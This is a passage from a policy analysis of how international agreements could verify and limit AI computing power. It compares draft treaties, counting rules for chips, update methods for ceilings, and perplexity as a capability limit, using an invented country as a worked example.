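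Electricity records are less distinctive. Data centres draw almost the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. The records also belong to the utility, so a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation to see them. Even when outsiders have identified an AI data centre, its power use gives only a rough idea of its compute, because newer chips do more arithmetic for each watt.

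Satellites would probably find a building that held 50,000 undeclared H100s, but probably not 50 sites with 1,000 each. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They mention whistleblowers and human intelligence as ways to fill the gap. Such sources helped Western agencies find Iran's enrichment plants.

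### Proposals for a treaty

Three studies list methods of checking but set no limit of their own: Scher and Thiergart's, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, and a 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, all three include inspectors, cameras, a register, devices on or beside the chips, and satellite images. Only the first two also include inspections of chip factories and electricity records.

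*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, covers checking in the most detail of the other proposals that include limits. It is the only one of the eight that would gather AI chips into monitored sites. Inspectors would have continuing access. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposed higher thresholds the same year. The table converts their limits on computing speed into H100s at the chip's 16-bit speed.

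| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Ban starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | Training runs of 10²⁴ operations |
| Miotti and colleagues | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s, or training runs of 10²⁷ operations |
| Aguirre | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s, or training runs of 10²⁷ operations |

The low threshold of 16 H100s is consistent with the draft's plan to monitor training runs of 10²² operations or more, since 16 H100s at peak speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. Satellites reliably find only sites about 600 times larger than the threshold, so the draft depends almost entirely on registers, declarations and informants to find unmonitored chips.

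A higher threshold would be easier to enforce today but would become inadequate. By CNAS's figure, the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 H100s now would take 16 in about six years. Developers are also learning to train one model across many sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that groups of about 5,000 chips could work together on a large training run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

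The studies disagree about whether to focus on tracking chips or finding hidden ones. Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips is feasible, but argue that the whole system depends on finding hidden ones, since inspectors could otherwise see only what governments chose to show them. The two positions are compatible for chips made after an agreement starts, because registering them at the factory would leave few to hide. For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten have the better argument. They estimate that around a million are unaccounted for, and old chips become more useful as training methods improve.

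Both studies make generous assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will on all sides. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, and leave out ordinary gaming chips and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device for AI chips in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. They thought most of the other methods in their report needed years of research, and that physical access could often substitute for them in the meantime.

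### What inspectors would learn

One objection to physical inspections is that inspectors would learn company secrets. The risk depends on what they are checking. To count chips, they need to see serial numbers and racks, which show how much compute a company has but not what it is doing. Timed replies reveal even less, because they give only a general location and nobody has to enter the building. To check that a company is not training a forbidden model, inspectors have to know something about the work itself, which could expose code, data and model weights that are among the company's most valuable assets.

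Scher and Thiergart describe ways to limit the exposure. Inspectors could rerun a sample of a company's declared work in a data centre that both governments trust, though Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Security features in recent Nvidia chips can restrict a machine to code that both sides have approved and hide each side's data from the other, but a determined government may be able to defeat them.

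They find it more promising to restrict the network. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code.

Opponents of location checks fear that a tool for tracking chips could become a tool for disabling them. Nvidia has promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill of that name, says the text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops chips from working outside an approved area. That answers the objection to the bill, though a foreign buyer might still worry about what a later Congress would add.

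A limit on quantity alone would avoid most of these problems, because inspectors would not need to know what the chips were computing. But governments may consider even a count sensitive if it tells a rival how much compute they have and where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten did not assess legal, commercial and sovereignty objections of this kind, but warn that such objections may block an agreement before technical limitations do.

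## One country counted under different rules

Governments have limited battleships, computers, missiles, tanks, centrifuges and AI chips. These rules are hard to compare because each applies to something different, so this section applies them all to one invented country. The country has 45,000 AI chips, belonging to an American-owned cloud company, a national firm and small users. The national firm then replaces its 15,000 H100s with the same number of newer Blackwells. The table uses total processing performance (TPP) and rounds each chip's score.

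| Owner | Chips | TPP per chip | Total before (million TPP) | Total after (million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned cloud | 10,000 Blackwells | 40,000 | 400 | 400 |
| National firm | 15,000 H100s, later Blackwells | 16,000, later 40,000 | 240 | 600 |
| Small users | 20,000 A100s | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole country | 45,000 | | 740 | 1,100 |
| Without the American cloud | 35,000 | | 340 | 700 |

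The country has little AI compute by 2026 standards. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The country's 740 million TPP is about 46,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of that total, and the upgrade raises it to only 69,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 105,000, which is 7% of the world's largest site.

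### Ceilings that the upgrade breaks

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allocated 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, to each country in its middle group. The next table uses that amount as the ceiling and changes only what counts towards it.

| Rule | Before | After | Within the ceiling after the upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips installed | 45,000 | 45,000 | Yes |
| 50,000 chips delivered | 45,000 | 60,000 | No |
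| 790 million TPP, every chip in the country | 740 million | 1,100 million | No |
| 790 million TPP, without the American cloud | 340 million | 700 million | Yes |
| 790 million TPP in licences, as BIS planned to count | 240 million | 840 or 600 million | Depends on the old H100s |

Counting installed chips, as the treaty on conventional forces in Europe counted tanks, misses the upgrade. If deliveries are counted instead, as under Qatar's quota, the 15,000 replacements would use up the quota, but they would do so even if they were no faster than the chips they replaced.

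Under BIS's own method, the American cloud would probably have had validated status and the small users could have bought under the exemption for small orders, so only the national firm's licences would count. If BIS had licensed both generations of the firm's chips since the start of 2025, the tally would be 240 + 600 = 840 million TPP. But BIS also wrote that chips would stop counting once their owner had scrapped or resold them, so the tally would fall to 600 million if the firm had done either with its old H100s. Whether the country is over its ceiling therefore depends on what the firm did with those chips and whether it told anyone. If it sold them to other users in the country, the tally could be 600 million TPP while the compute there was 1,340 million.

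The Washington Naval Treaty dealt with this better by giving a navy that replaced a battleship 18 months to get rid of the old one. But the navy had to wait until the old ship was 20 years old, and under that rule a firm with H100s from 2022 could not replace them until 2042. The nuclear deal with Iran allowed only the IR-1 centrifuge to enrich uranium for its first ten years. A similar rule for chips would make the swap a violation on the first day, whatever the total.

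The American limits on exported computers applied to each machine, and the 2026 limit of 21,000 TPP on chips for China applies to each chip. Under a limit of this kind, the hypothetical country could have a million H100s but no Blackwells.

Finally, suppose the firm has switched on only half of its Blackwells. START I's method, which assumed that every missile of a type carried the same number of warheads, still gives 1,100 million TPP. New START's method, which counted the warheads actually on board, gives 800 million, just over the ceiling, but the firm could bring that back to 1,100 million the same day by switching on the rest.

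### What each unit shows

The size of the upgrade varies considerably with the unit used to measure it. The memory and power figures below are based on Nvidia's data sheets for the 80-gigabyte A100 and the Blackwell chip in the GB200.

| Unit | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0% |
| Rated power of the chips | 30.5 megawatts | 38 megawatts | 25% |
| Memory bandwidth | 170,000 terabytes a second | 240,000 terabytes a second | 41% |
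| TPP | 740 million | 1,100 million | 49% |
| H100-equivalents by TPP | 46,000 | 69,000 | 49% |

H100-equivalents here are TPP divided by 16,000, so they have the same flaws as TPP. If the firm had bought GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, the country's total would be 1,400 million TPP, or 1,000 million without the American cloud, and both would exceed the ceiling. The firm would have gained no 16-bit performance over the GB200s, which left it 90 million TPP below the ceiling.

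TPP can also be wrong in the other direction. If the firm had swapped its H100s for H200s, the country's TPP would not have changed, even though H200s fetch data from memory 43% faster and so can run a large model faster.

Counting only chips will miss more computing power as suppliers ship more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which makes TPUs (Google's AI chips), shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful than in the second quarter.

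Memory bandwidth seems an obvious replacement for TPP when the concern is how many models a country can run. It has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. From the A100 to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, low-precision speed rose at least 56-fold and bandwidth 11-fold, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, published by a venture capital firm. (Part of the 56-fold gain probably comes from using shorter numbers, which TPP corrects for.) A ceiling set in bandwidth would therefore loosen more slowly than one set in TPP for a buyer that waits for better chips.

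But bandwidth per chip leaves out the links between chips. Epoch AI published an index in November 2026 that covers both. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents it as a better guide than operations per second to how well hardware runs models. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). A TPP ceiling would have missed much of that growth. The index would still be an awkward legal unit, because it depends on assumptions about the work the chips are doing, and those assumptions will change.

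Outsiders can check electric power at big sites, but chips do more computing per watt every year. The record for power at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026). Together, these rates imply that compute per watt at the largest sites grows by about 43% a year. A fixed power ceiling would therefore allow about 43% more compute each year, though it would loosen more slowly than a ceiling on chips.

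### Whose chips

The choice of aggregation rule can change the country's total more than the upgrade did. The table shows the total after the upgrade under six rules. Where a rule depends on an arrangement, the table uses an invented one.

| Chips counted by | Arrangement | Country's total (million TPP) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Every chip in the country | 1,100 |
| Owner | Local owners only | 700 |
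| Parent company | An American company buys the national firm | 100 |
| Operator | The American cloud runs the national firm's chips | 100 |
| User | The cloud rents half of its chips to the national firm | 900 |
| Linked site | The national firm's connected data centres, the largest group in the country | 600 |

Each of these rules has a precedent or has been proposed. The adapted European treaty of 1999 set ceilings by location and by owner, and the American rules classify a company as Chinese based on its parent. Qatar's quota is counted by operator, at least as the Commerce Department announced it. A government could use a contract to keep its firms under a ceiling counted by parent or operator, without moving any chips.

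Counting by user comes closest to what most governments worry about. In the rental example, a count by user would attribute 800 million TPP to the national firm alone, more than the whole country's allocation, while a count by owner would attribute 600 million to it. After publishing estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, Epoch AI added separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running models (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Much of the world's AI compute isn't used by the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But users change by the hour, and only the operator knows who they are.

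The small users have 44% of the country's chips but, after the upgrade, only 9% of its TPP. Leaving them out would cut the number of chips to count by nearly half, but it would also reopen the gap left by the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption.

### Keeping the limit up to date

Nvidia's leading chip went from 4,992 TPP in 2020 to about 60,000 in 2025, a gain of about 64% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwells.

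The computing power of the largest clusters has grown faster than that of individual chips because owners also buy more chips each time. Epoch AI puts the biggest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a doubling about every eleven months, much slower than the recent pace of every seven months.

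The next table starts with a ceiling of 50,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, which is 3.3% of Colossus 2's capacity, and projects it for two years under four update methods. The range in the last column covers both growth rates for the largest site.

| Method | Ceiling after two years (H100-equivalents) | Share of the largest site |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 50,000 | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| Published schedule, rising eightfold in two years as BIS's did | 400,000 | 2.5% to 5.6% |
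| Ratio to the supplier's holdings, growing 3.3-fold a year | 545,000 | 3.4% to 7.7% |
| Yearly review that restores the 3.3% share, just before the second review | 109,000 to 164,000 | 1.0% to 1.5% |

The table uses the 3.3-fold growth rate that Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives for the world's installed AI compute since 2022. This should be a fair stand-in for growth in American holdings, because 72% of the compute shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

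A fixed limit worked for nuclear warheads because a warhead mattered about as much in 2026 as in 2011, so negotiators could leave the limit of 1,550 unchanged for fifteen years. Tonnage totals for battleships also lasted, though by the end aircraft carriers had begun to make battleships less important. The fixed limits on exported computers, however, were out of date in under four years. The 2025 allocation of 50,000 H100s was half the size of xAI's 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis when BIS announced it, and 22 months later it was a thirtieth the size of the largest site.

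A schedule works poorly when its forecast is wrong. BIS's schedule for validated firms was to end at 320,000 H100s in January 2027. If the record has been doubling every seven months, it passed that size around July 2025, and the intended lag of 12 months would have grown to nearly 18. Iran's schedule for newer centrifuges had a better basis because inspectors could limit the number of machines Iran made, whereas nobody can limit how quickly TSMC's customers outside the invented country build.

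A ceiling set as a ratio needs no forecast, and it would soon rise enough to permit the invented country's upgrade. The country's 1,100 million TPP is 39% over the ceiling. A ceiling tied to holdings that grow 3.3-fold a year would reach that level in little more than three months, and BIS's schedule would reach it in about four. The upgrade would therefore be illegal in January and legal by May, although nothing about the country had changed.

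How fast a limit set as a ratio rises depends on what the ratio refers to. Quarterly sales of AI compute have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, so a limit tied to sales would rise more slowly than one tied to holdings. BIS's ratio for H200 exports to China refers to a single ageing product, so that limit will keep up with neither total sales nor holdings. Japanese officers objected to the 5:3 naval ratio precisely because it kept its meaning.

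Reviews let officials consider what the item can do now, but in practice they have tended to raise limits. American officials raised the civilian computer limit for countries like China five times in under three years, and the European parties raised Russia's regional limit to fit the forces it already had. The main exception is the naval conference of 1930, which brought cruisers and submarines under national totals for three of the powers. Yearly reviews are also slow for this purpose. At the seven-month doubling pace, a ceiling would shrink to 30% of its intended size, relative to the largest site, before each review.

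### How well compute still tracks capability

Limits on compute assume that a quantity of compute corresponds to something a government cares about. By Epoch AI's figures, developers have increased the compute used to build leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, at a fairly steady rate, but capability has not risen steadily. Epoch's index of model capabilities gained about 6 points a year with older kinds of model, and has gained 14 a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90% acceleration beginning in April 2024, and notes that developers were then putting more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and feedback.

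A fixed limit on compute also permits more capable systems over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of this reduction range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates: Epoch AI's halving every eight months, Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold fall each year, and a measurement of about threefold by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at "several times" a year, and possibly ten times or more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold. For each level of a benchmark, it fits a line through the successive models that reached that level with the least compute so far.

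The table shows how long a country with 50,000 H100s would need to wait before it could train what takes 1.5 million H100s today, a gap of 30-fold. The formula is

years = ln 30 ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute needed)

| Yearly fall | Estimate | Time to close a 30-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | Epoch AI, halving every eight months | 3.3 years |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's higher possibility | 1.5 years |
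| 16-fold | MIRI, low | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high | 10 months |

The higher figures probably overstate what a capped country could do alone. MIRI's method follows whichever model matched an earlier one using the least computing power, and small developers can learn from the outputs of other developers' stronger models. MIRI also weights the capability levels by judgement. The lower figures look safer for a country working from scratch, and even on those figures it would close the gap in about three years.

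The most direct evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that some of these models were at the frontier of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has wanted regulators to lower their threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations.

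The national firm's 15,000 Blackwells can perform 10²⁶ operations in about 31 days at peak speed, or in roughly three months at a third of peak speed. Its old H100s would have needed nearly eight months at a third of their peak speed. The invented country could therefore match the training compute of most of this year's Claude models and still be compliant under the rule that leaves out the American cloud.

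That doesn't mean it could build them, because it would lack Anthropic's methods and data and the much larger amount of compute that a developer spends on experiments. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, nonetheless argues that the disclosure is very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to be dangerous. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Both points are fair, but the worry about unmonitored clusters matters more for anyone writing a treaty, since the thresholds of 10²⁷ operations in some 2025 proposals would have missed nearly everything Anthropic described.

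In a capped country, the national firm could download a model more easily than it could train one. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the firm downloaded one, the ceiling would limit only how many copies it could run.

Running copies of AI models may come to matter more than training them. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast, and that a shortage of compute for experiments has not held it back. He thinks such a shortage could still slow research later. If he is right about progress so far, the chips a country uses to run AI researchers do more for it than the chips it reserves for one big training run, and the ceiling would have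 to cover both uses, which TPP does clumsily.

### A limit on how well models predict text

If compute is becoming a poor proxy, one response is to limit capability directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way to measure it on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of text. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words),

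perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor scores 1. A model that is always choosing between four equally likely tokens scores 4. The average inside the brackets, without the exponential, is the pretraining loss.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and loosen them as safety methods improve. They backed perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ" they have. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not choose a first limit, a body to check it or a penalty.

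Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with his own company's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers could game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The Washington treaty similarly pushed navies towards cruisers when it capped battleships and left cruisers uncapped.

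OpenAI's data raise a further doubt about what the measure tracks. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before that date and about 14% a year after it. Broader indices of capability show no such break. METR's hypothesis for the gap is that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

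The cause of the break matters for compute ceilings, because a ceiling on chips would have done little to slow a jump that came mostly from better algorithms. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, thinks OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used compute it already had. On that account, part of the jump came from compute.

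Limits on perplexity would also be much harder to police than limits on chips. An inspector would need access to the model and a test text that no developer had trained on, and scores on different texts can't be compared, whereas manufacturers publish a chip's speed and anyone can multiply it by the number of chips. Perplexity limits would bind developers instead of countries, so the invented country's national firm could download a model that met every limit, or one from a developer that had never agreed to any.

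### Where the cases differ

The invented country represents countries that have quite different relations with whoever set the limit, and those differences affect how far the older cases apply.

| Limited item | Who accepted limits | Civilian demand | Owners | Pace of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | Five powers, on each other | None | Five governments | Ships replaceable after 20 years |
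| Exported computers | Buyers, on American terms | Strong | Many firms and institutes | Limits out of date within four years |
| Nuclear weapons | Two powers, on each other | None | Two governments | Slow |
| Tanks and aircraft | 22 states, on each other | Almost none | 22 governments, later 30 | Slow |
| Centrifuges | Iran, for sanctions relief | Some, for reactor fuel | One government | Newer machines 3 to 4 times faster |
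| AI chips | Buyers, on American terms | Very strong | Many firms, some foreign | About 64% a year per chip |

The naval and nuclear limits were reciprocal, so each power could see that breaking its limit would release the others from theirs. The invented country has no such reason to comply. Its supplier has no such reason to keep the terms, as the UAE found when BIS exempted its largest buyers less than eight months after setting a limit for G42. But one party can end reciprocal limits, as Japan did in 1934, and Russia suspended two of them.

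The national firm's 15,000 Blackwells would cost roughly $430 million at the price Reuters reported in 2025, and Nvidia, the cloud company and the firm's customers would all lose something if the upgrade were forbidden. Battleships had no rental business to protect, and only the computer controls faced this kind of commercial pressure. Exporters and officials raised those limits until little was left of them. There are fewer chip suppliers now, which helps, but demand is larger.

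The treaties also dealt with governments, which own their tanks and know roughly where they are. AI chips belong to companies, a few of which own most of them. In September 2026, Epoch AI's tracker of big data centres covered 86 sites, few enough to count, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The rest is spread over an unknown number of smaller sites like the ones that hold the invented country's A100s.

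Chips differ most sharply from the weapons limited by earlier treaties in how quickly they become obsolete. Battleships stayed in the count for two decades, and inspectors in 1995 still counted tanks from the 1950s. By January 2026, less than four years after Nvidia announced the H100, the chip brought in under a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder. Negotiators took nearly two years to agree on the limits in the European treaty, a period that would span a whole generation of chips.
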